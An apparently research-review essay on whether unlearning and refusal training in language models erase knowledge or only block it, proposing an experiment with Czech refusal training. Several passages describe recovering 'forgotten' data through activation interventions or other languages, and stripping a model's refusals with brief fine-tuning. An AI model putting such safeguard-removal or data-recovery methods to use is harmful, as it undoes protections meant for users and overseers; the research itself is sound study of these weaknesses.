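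A strict test can also exaggerate the loss. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), for many unlearned facts, models almost never gave the correct answer word for word, but their answers were still clearly close to it in meaning.

There is good evidence that "forgotten" information often survives inside a model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that a simple linear formula could still extract information about the forgotten data from models' internal activity. Models that kept more of this information also tended to be more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct the data, so the information was probably usable. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) shows mathematically that training can hide a fact by changing only the part of the model that turns internal activity into words, leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

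### What unlearning changes in a multilingual model

Xiang and colleagues looked for these signs in their models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. They asked a model the same question in English and in another language, and scored how similar its internal activity was at each layer. Unlearning left this similarity about the same in the early and middle layers and changed it mainly in the later layers. They saw the same pattern when they compared the activity for one English question before and after unlearning.

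This suggests that unlearning left the stage that languages share mostly unchanged. However, the scores are high even for unrelated questions, and Xiang and colleagues warn that similar activity doesn't guarantee that a model is retrieving the same fact. A second analysis, which plotted the activity on a two-dimensional map, found that unlearning had clearly moved the activity for Chinese questions by the tenth layer, so the change is concentrated in late layers but not confined to them. If the facts had been completely erased, the activity should have returned to where it was before the model learned them, but it did not.

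A model can also know a fact and fail to express it in the language of the question, even when no training has suppressed it. Models that had learned facts only in English did badly when Xiang and colleagues asked about them in other languages. Telling the models to answer in English raised their scores by 61 points for German questions and by 27 to 30 points for Russian, Chinese and Turkish ones. These models had not yet unlearned anything, so the result doesn't show that unlearned facts come back when a model answers in another language. In language pairs with larger gains, more of the forgetting also tended to be shared between the two languages. The correlation was 0.50, which accounts for a quarter of the variation.

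The best evidence for blocking comes from Xiang and colleagues, who altered the internal activity of models that had unlearned the facts. With no further training, this intervention recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. It contained no information about the forgotten authors, so it couldn't have taught the models the answers. Random interventions of the same size recovered much less. Although the researchers used only English questions to develop the intervention, it also restored some facts in the other languages, so the languages must share part of the blocking.

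They adjusted its settings to recover as many of the forgotten facts as possible, so 50% and 90% are upper limits. The models had also unlearned only 1% of the facts, all learned through recent fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues caution that results may differ when models unlearn more facts, or facts from their original training.

Unlearned facts often remain available through other languages. When Skow and colleagues unlearned facts in one language, fewer than 20% of the routes to those facts through other languages and scripts closed as completely as the original route. Lizzo and Heck report that after unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed a forgetting test in Hindi written in Latin letters but failed it in Hindi's usual script. They distinguish passing such a test from the stronger claim that the information can't be extracted by any route. But a fact's survival in Hindi doesn't prove that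 its English version was only blocked, because a model may store part of each fact separately for each language.

### "Spurious forgetting"

Fine-tuning can also hide abilities that nobody meant to remove. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites an early example from 2023. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found that abilities that seemed lost after fine-tuning in English could reappear when they translated the prompt into another language. They suggested that fine-tuning had changed which task the model inferred from a prompt but had left the ability in place.

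Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named and tested the phenomenon in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the old facts had been erased, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers the retraining couldn't have taught it. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% if they did this during the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96% even after all 62,500 steps. They concluded that the model had kept its knowledge but lost "task alignment", their term for the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task.

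Refusal can also disappear and return this way. Zheng and colleagues used very brief training to cut the share of harmful requests that a Llama 2 model handled safely from 100% to 0%, then restored it to about 99% with ten examples of refusals. Xie and colleagues used ten examples to train a reasoning model to refuse. This may also have revived an old habit, because the ordinary Qwen model from which the reasoning model was built gave safe answers to 83% of harmful prompts. Neither study compared these models with one that had never learned to refuse, so some of the recovery may have been quick new learning.

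Zheng and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the bottom layers, those nearest the input, and keeping these layers fixed raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Xiang and colleagues found most of the change near the output. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different kinds of training and changing an early layer also alters everything after it. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that task alignment affects mainly the first few pieces of text in an answer. If so, a model that starts its answers badly may appear to lack knowledge it still has, and retraining only the output layers could fix this.

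What looks like lost knowledge is sometimes partly due to answer format and chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They ran the same training three times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. Two of the models scored about 76% on a Greek reasoning test, and the third scored 69%. The lowest-scoring model left out the required final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. A seven-point drop after a single training run is therefore weak evidence of forgetting.

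### How one shift can hide thousands of facts

Palit and colleagues worked out how a model can lose access to facts it still has. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people. The answers about group A, such as home towns and employers, all came from one half of a list, and the answers about group B came from the other half. Then they trained the model on new people, using only answers from group B's half.

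The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though group A never appeared in training again, and then slowly declined. The questions all have a similar form, such as "The hometown of [name] is", so learning about the new people at first shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction for every question, which favoured the answers in group B's half.

Suppose the right answer for someone in group A is Boston, and the model gives Boston a score of 5 and Paris, which is in group B's half of the answers, a score of 3. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in group B's half, Paris scores 7 and the model chooses it over Boston. But Boston still scores higher than the other answers in its own half, so the model hasn't lost the information that connects this person with Boston.

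Palit and colleagues split the change in each answer's score into two parts:

change in score = common shift + change specific to that fact

Subtracting the common shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The common shift therefore blocks access to the lost ability, while the changes specific to each fact gradually erase it. The shift shrank again once the model had learned the new facts individually, because by then it made them harder to tell apart.

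The researchers found the same collapse and partial recovery in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, when they taught it random facts about invented people. When they instead taught it who makes real products, the old facts never came back by themselves. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shift stayed useful and training didn't reverse it. Removing the largest shared component of the weight changes brought most of the old facts back in this case too.

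Something similar could happen to languages. If every answer in the training data is in English, a shift towards English words across all its answers could hide a model's Czech without damaging it. This would fit the stable exam scores in the Czech case, but it would not fit the case of the model that stopped replying in German after training on German refusals. Palit and colleagues also tested facts, not languages.

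### Training that does erase

Blocking can turn into erasure if the training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on text that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French within 100 steps. For a while, though, it kept some ability to process French, because it could still use a French passage to predict the English sentence that followed.

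The model then trained on mixed English and French text again. If it had trained on English alone for 100 steps, it recovered its French almost immediately. If it had done so for 1,000 steps or more, it relearned French nearly as slowly as a model that had only ever seen English. That model is a fairer baseline than an untrained one because knowing English makes French easier to learn.

The results were similar when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on French alone, and when they used Turkish instead of French. Erasure therefore doesn't require closely related languages. The researchers did not set out to measure whether French disappears faster than Turkish, and they ran each fine-tuning only once, so the experiment can't show whether erasure is faster when the languages are closely related.

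They studied the cause in more detail using an artificial grammar. The model stopped using certain rules because every training step pushed its weights in a consistent direction. Its internal representation of those rules decayed much later, through the accumulation of small random movements that happen because each step uses a different batch of examples. If η is again the step size, or learning rate, and t is the number of steps, the weights move roughly this far:

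consistent pushes: distance ≈ η · t

random pushes: distance ≈ η · √t

At a third of the learning rate, consistent pushes need 3 times as many steps to move a model's weights a given distance, and random pushes need 9 times as many. When Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, the two kinds of forgetting slowed down in this way. The decay continued on the same schedule even when they stopped the training from pushing the unwanted rules any lower, so continued suppression wasn't causing it. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the decay.

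A model comes closest to forgetting through disuse when its training text no longer contains any French. Damage to its French from other changes then goes uncorrected, whereas the passage of time alone would not weaken it.

The learning rate may also explain why Zheng and colleagues could recover nearly everything after 62,500 steps, while French was mostly gone after 1,000. Their learning rate started at a twelfth of the one used in the French experiment. If random drift follows the same rule in both models, the French model's 1,000 steps correspond to

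12² × 1,000 = 144,000 steps

at the lower rate, more than twice as many as Zheng and colleagues used. This is only a rough comparison, because the models and data were different. Their model also kept practising the same kind of question, whereas the French model had no reason to use French.

Unlearning can do permanent damage too. Xu and colleagues made a model called Yi-6B forget batches of scientific abstracts and computer code one after another, then briefly retrained it on the forgotten material. The model's accuracy on this material was 78.9% at the start. The methods in the table are NPO and gradient ascent, which is GradDiff without the part that protects the retain set:

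| Method | Batches | Learning rate | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100 | 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 100 | 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 6 | 0.00003 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| NPO | 100 | 0.00003 | 37.8% | 57.0% |

The change in a model's internal activity was a better guide to whether the loss was permanent than its score straight after unlearning. The models that fell to 9.1% and 0.0% scored almost equally badly, but only one recovered. Its internal activity had shifted by about 12 units, compared with 133 for the other model. After retraining, these distances had fallen to about 1 and 105.

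Xu and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the changes. A small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving its earlier layers intact. A high learning rate and many rounds of unlearning produce large changes across many layers, and these changes compound each other.

Recovery after retraining on the forgotten material is weaker evidence that the ability survived, because the retraining could have taught the model the same things again. Xu and colleagues also found that retraining on a tenth of the material restored performance, which is better evidence that much of the rest had survived. The model that failed to recover also scored 0% on material it was supposed to keep, and only 1.8% after retraining, so the unlearning had wrecked it in general, which is hard to describe as forgetting particular facts.

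Xu and colleagues came closest to permanent, selective forgetting with a method that changes only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep also fell by 14 points, and retraining on unrelated text is a weak test of whether any forgotten material remains. They call this forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible.

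Refusal training probably did not erase abilities in general in the experiments where exam scores stayed the same. This is less clear for reasoning, which kept getting worse when Xie and colleagues used more examples than the model needed to start refusing. That decline is consistent with a quick change in behaviour followed by slower damage. Because they tried to prevent the loss, not reverse it, their results don't show whether the reasoning ability was erased or only blocked.

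### Blocked access without a controller

An AI model can keep an ability but lose access to it without actively inhibiting it. In Green's model, suppression depends on an attention system that follows the speaker's goal. None of the recoveries described here requires such a system. A fixed change in the late layers can make one kind of output so likely that another never appears, even if no part of the AI model detects the unwanted output and suppresses it.

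In the experiment with Boston and Paris, the training didn't include the old facts, so it didn't directly suppress them. They became inaccessible as a side effect of making other answers more likely. The French model likewise wasn't penalized for writing French and just learned to continue in English. The unlearning that Xiang and colleagues used is closer to inhibition because it trained the model directly against the true answers. But the resulting change in the weights could still be a fixed bias towards replies such as "I'm not sure."

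A strong habit can also make an ability hard to use. After the Greek fine-tuning, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. They could clearly still reason in English, since they did so for English questions. Yet when Kirouane and Petrocheilos told them to think in English, they did so less than half the time.

Nor can a model's answers always show whether training has weakened the right answer or strengthened its competitor. If Boston and Paris are the only possible answers, with scores a and b, the probability of Boston is:

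p(Boston) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If Boston scores 5 and Paris scores 3, Boston has a probability of 0.88. Adding 4 to Paris's score reduces this to 0.12, and so does subtracting 4 from Boston's. Psychologists would describe only the subtraction as suppression, but the model would give the same answers either way.

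## What test would tell inhibition apart from ordinary interference?

Several teams have trained language models on schedules that imitate how bilingual people learn, such as learning one language and then another. This training isn't designed to suppress anything, so it shows how much ability in a language a model can lose through ordinary learning. A test for inhibition has to find a loss that ordinary learning can't explain.

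### Models that move from one language to another

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu and colleagues asked whether models lose a first language the way people do. Adults who emigrate don't usually forget their first language entirely, but some children adopted abroad do. The researchers trained two kinds of small model on English, making six passes through 600 million tokens (pieces of words), and then trained them the same way on German or Finnish.

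The models forgot almost all of their English, judging by how badly they predicted English text afterwards. When the researchers reversed the languages and used 48 passes instead of six, the models still lost a substantial amount of their first language. Long experience therefore didn't protect the first language, although it seems to in adults. Mixing English into the second stage prevented the loss completely.

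The researchers could make the models more like adults by adding a penalty for changing weights that mattered for English:

loss = loss on the new language + λ · sum of F · (w − w₀)²

Here w is a weight's current value, w₀ is its value at the end of the English training, F estimates how much English depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the models kept much of their English but learned the second language less well. Making the weights harder to change produced this human-like pattern without suppressing either language.

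Ordinary training also seems to do the least harm to similar languages. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, small models trained first on English, then only on another language. Their English got worse in every case, but least after Dutch, more after Spanish or Polish, and most after Greek. Some shared grammar survived in the Dutch and Spanish models, where an English sentence still made the same sentence structure more likely in the new language.

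*Beetle* (Salhan, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 285 bilingual models that all had English as their second language. When English was added partway through training, the models abruptly got worse at their first language and then partly recovered. The disruption was larger for Chinese and Hindi than for Dutch and German, though differences in script may have contributed. Salhan and colleagues suggest that the languages were competing for capacity, but the models' capacity stayed the same while they recovered, so at least some of the decline must have come from the transition itself.

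Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, compared German with Finnish as the language learned after English. They used a tiny model, with 2,490 training sentences per language and one run per condition. They also measured changes in internal activity rather than ability, so their results are weak evidence about which language does more damage.

A stronger language can deteriorate more than a weaker one without any inhibition. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained speech models on recordings of adults talking to young children, first in English for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then only in French or Japanese. Models with more English training tended to lose more of their ability to tell English sounds apart, perhaps because they had more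 to lose, while those with little English training improved. Green's model also predicts that the stronger language will be affected more, so finding this in a fine-tuned model wouldn't be enough to show inhibition.

AI models most closely match people in how they recover a lost language. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated international adoption by training speech recognition models on one language and then abruptly switching to another. A model switched from German to French soon did about as badly on German recordings as on scrambled input. Yet it relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than a model trained only on French needed to learn it.

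Plantinga and colleagues also tested a model that had moved from English to French, to check whether early experience of any Germanic language would help. The German "adoptee" needed 12.8% fewer steps than that model, so most of its advantage came from German itself. The advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the model's earliest layers, which process sound before it is sorted into speech sounds, with those of a model that had never learned German. Similarly, the human adoptees had kept traces of sounds but have not been shown to have kept words.

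Learning two languages together does much less harm. Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, found that models trained on 50 million words of English and 50 million of Spanish, Chinese or Dutch were about as good at English as models trained on the English alone. The result held even when the researchers shuffled the Spanish text, so adding a second language did no measurable harm whether or not the model could learn anything useful from it.

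### Simulating switching and forgetting

No published experiment seems to have measured whether switching languages harms a language model's performance more in its stronger language. The nearest work, *LLM Task Interference* (2024), found that models performed worse when the task changed partway through a conversation, but the degree of difference between the tasks explained little of the drop. In *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026) replaced about 10% of the words in training text with translations. This barely changed the scores of English–Dutch models on tests without further training, but lowered the Chinese scores of English–Chinese models by about four points. The study measured how mixed text affects learning and did not test the effect of switching languages after training.

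*Language switching in bilingual production* (Filippi, Karaminis and Thomas, 2013) compares switching in people and neural networks. Twenty Italian–English bilinguals read words aloud. Switching into Italian, their stronger language, slowed them more than switching into English, and this slowdown was greater for words spelled the same in both languages. The researchers then built two small networks with different assumptions about control, because they thought the usual explanation, inhibition, was incomplete. If reactivating Italian takes effort, suppressing it might take just as much. Switching into English would then be equally slow, and inhibition would predict no asymmetry.

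Simulations of retrieval-induced forgetting raise the same difficulty. Norman, Newman and Detre (2007), in *A Neural Network Model of Retrieval-Induced Forgetting*, explained the effect with a network that includes inhibition. But *Retrieval-induced forgetting in recall* reports that a model based only on competition can also explain why retrieving an item harms memory for related items while studying it doesn't. Raaijmakers (2016), in *On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting*, found a similar problem with another test. Some researchers had argued that if practised items block related ones, people who improve most on the practised items should also show the most forgetting of related ones. In simulations without inhibition, this correlation usually did not appear, so its absence in people is only weak evidence for inhibition.

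Direct tests of this effect in language models also seem to be missing. *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (Capuano, Boschert and Kaup, 2025) tested a related effect, in which people remember something less well after denying a false statement about it than after confirming a true one. ChatGPT-3.5 showed the effect, GPT-4o mini showed it only marginally, and a Llama 3 model didn't show it. This kind of forgetting happens within a prompt, and *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) warns against confusing it with forgetting caused by training.

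### Four explanations for the same loss

Suppose a model gets worse at Slovak after developers train it to refuse harmful requests in Czech. There are at least four possible reasons:

- **Active inhibition.** The model still has its Slovak, but training has added something that holds it down when it competes with the wanted reply.
- **Overlapping weights.** Slovak depends on the weights that the Czech training changed.
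- **Drift.** The refusals are unlike anything the model would have written, so learning them moves it a long way from its old behaviour. Other unfamiliar text would do the same.
- **Refusal that has spread too widely.** The model's Slovak is fine, but it declines to answer harmless questions.

| | Inhibition | Overlap | Drift | Spread of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger language | Loses more, because it competes more | Could lose more or less | Probably loses less than a fragile one | No special loss |
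| Close and distant languages | Close ones lose more, if they compete more | Close ones change more, for better or worse | Little difference | Little difference, if the model recognises requests equally well |
| Recovery | Fast, even for material the repair didn't include | Slow where training has overwritten something | Fast at first, slower after long training | Immediate once the refusals stop |
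| Harmless requests | Worse answers where the suppressed language competes | Worse or better answers | Worse answers, probably in many languages | Refusals, but good answers otherwise |
| Equal training without refusals | Little loss | Similar effects | Similar loss if the text is equally unfamiliar | No loss |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The last row is the most useful because the predictions in the other rows are so similar. For example, either inhibition or overlap could weaken Slovak more than Hungarian, but only overlap predicts that ordinary Czech training would have much the same effect.

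### Training refusals only in Czech

Researchers could use mostly existing methods to train a model to refuse in Czech, then test it in Slovak, Polish, Lithuanian and Hungarian. Slovak is very close to Czech, Polish belongs to the same branch of the Slavic family, Lithuanian is a more distant relative, and Hungarian is unrelated. All five languages use the Latin alphabet, which removes the differences in script that mattered so much in the unlearning experiments. Testing English too would show how the training affects a stronger language.

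The model should have read equal amounts of text in the four test languages. Few released models have, so the researchers would probably have to train their own, with perhaps a few billion weights. Equal numbers of tokens aren't enough if a token carries more information in one language than another. Salhan and colleagues therefore built tokenisers that compress both of a model's languages equally. A second model trained on much more Slovak than Hungarian, and a third trained on the reverse, would separate the effect of a language's closeness from the effect of its strength in the model.

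Next, the researchers would teach the model to follow instructions using ordinary examples in every language, with no safety training. This avoids starting from a model whose refusals someone has removed, which may already be fragile. They would then give copies of this model different further training, much as Yoon and colleagues did with their matched pair:

- **Refusal run:** 3,000 harmful Czech requests, each with a refusal in Czech.
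- **Ordinary run:** 3,000 harmless Czech requests with helpful answers about as long as the refusals.
- **Unfamiliar run:** the same harmless requests with correct answers in a stiff official style, chosen so that the starting model finds them as improbable as the refusals.

The refusal run would need several strengths. One suitable formula combines supervised fine-tuning with the unlearning method NPO:

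loss = −log p(refusal) + α · (NPO loss on the harmful Czech answer)

When α is zero, the training only makes refusals more likely. Raising α also directly makes harmful answers less likely. If the loss in Slovak grows with α, direct suppression is a plausible cause. But a higher α could also make the model drift further, so researchers should compare versions that have drifted equally far on harmless Czech prompts.

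They would need to measure four things separately in each language:

- **Knowledge:** exam questions and short open questions, with correct answers accepted in any language.
- **Fluency:** how well the model predicts new text, and how native speakers rate its writing without knowing which run produced it.
- **Language consistency:** the language of each reply to a harmless request, with refusals counted separately. Slovak replies that slip into Czech would point towards overlap.
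- **Helpfulness:** how often a judge prefers the ordinary run's answer to the refusal run's, again with refusals counted separately.

### Which result would favour which explanation?

The next table uses invented numbers to show how many percentage points a score might fall under each explanation alone. The score is the share of harmless questions that the model answers correctly and in the right language. It starts at 70% in both languages.

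| Test language and run | Inhibition | Overlap | Drift | Spread of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak, refusal run | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hungarian, refusal run | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Slovak, ordinary run | 2 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Hungarian, ordinary run | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Slovak, unfamiliar run | 3 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| Slovak, refusal run, answered questions only | 19 | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| Slovak, refusal run, after a small repair | 2 | 12 | 9 | 1 |

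Slovak falls by 20 points in every column, so that drop alone would not show which explanation is right. If the loss disappears when researchers leave out the questions the model refused, refusal has spread too widely. If the unfamiliar run lowers scores as much as the refusal run but the ordinary run lowers them only a little, drift is the likely cause. If all three runs lower scores by similar amounts, mostly in Slovak, overlap is more likely.

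To look for inhibition, researchers can subtract the effect of ordinary Czech training in each language, then compare the two languages:

extra Slovak loss = (Slovak refusal − Slovak ordinary) − (Hungarian refusal − Hungarian ordinary)

This is (20 − 2) − (6 − 1) = 13 points in the inhibition column and 1 or 2 points in the others.

One run per condition wouldn't be enough. The scores of the three Greek models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation and five runs per condition, the 95% interval around the extra loss would be roughly 8 points either way, if the four averages are independent. An extra loss of 13 points would stand out, but one of 5 could easily be chance.

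Even a reliable 13 points wouldn't rule out overlap. Under the gradient rule, training on refusals can conflict with Slovak while training on ordinary Czech answers agrees with it, and the bilingual models suggest that ordinary training does fairly little harm to close languages. Varying α, the strength of suppression, would help separate the two explanations. If Slovak falls by 8 points when α is zero, then by 14 and 20 as α rises, with drift held equal, that would favour inhibition. If it falls by 20 points every time, learning to refuse is enough to cause the loss, and pushing down the harmful answers adds nothing.

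### Looking for suppression itself

Researchers would also have to check whether Slovak has become less available or its competitors have become stronger. In the Boston and Paris example, the model's answers couldn't show which had happened. Adding a third answer, Rome, that the training shouldn't have affected would reveal it:

log( p(Boston) / p(Rome) ) = score of Boston − score of Rome

Suppose Boston starts with a score of 5 and Rome with 1. Adding 4 to Paris's score leaves the gap between Boston and Rome at 4, but subtracting 4 from Boston's score reduces it to zero. For Slovak, researchers could compare the right word's score with the scores of unrelated Slovak words and of numerals, which look the same in all these languages. If the right word fell relative to both, that would mean training had lowered that particular word's score. If the whole language had become less available, Slovak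 words would fall together relative to the numerals.

This comparison provides the neutral baseline that MacLeod's definition of inhibition requires, though a fixed bias in the weights could produce the same drop. If suppression also works as it does in Green's model, the Slovak words that were most probable before the refusal training should drop the most in probability. Their drop would have to be larger than in the ordinary run, because results from Koga's speech models suggest that the strongest items may lose the most anyway.

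Another possible test comes from *A retrieval-specific mechanism of adaptive forgetting in the mammalian brain*, in which rats repeatedly retrieved memories of some objects and then explored a new one. If the practised memories simply block weaker ones, the rats should have trouble remembering the new object too, but not if the practice suppressed competing memories, because the rats hadn't yet encountered the new object when they practised.

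For a model, researchers could put a new invented fact in the prompt after the refusal training and ask about it in Slovak. If the model can report new facts but not old ones, the training has affected particular memories. If it can report neither, the problem is more general. The test is less decisive than for rats, because suppressing Slovak as a whole would also affect new facts.

The repair needs a fair comparison as well. Researchers could briefly train the refusal model on Slovak and test it on Slovak facts that the repair didn't include. They could also count how many steps it takes to reach its old level, and compare that with a model that knows Czech but has never seen Slovak:

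saving = 1 − (steps for the refusal model / steps for the model without Slovak)

The second model controls for how much knowing Czech helps. A large saving would be evidence against erasure, but it would be consistent with both inhibition and a fixed bias.

Finally, the researchers should repeat the experiment with refusals in Hungarian. Slovak might lose most after Czech training because it is close to Czech, or because this model's Slovak is easy to damage. If Slovak also loses most after Hungarian training, closeness to Czech is probably not the reason.
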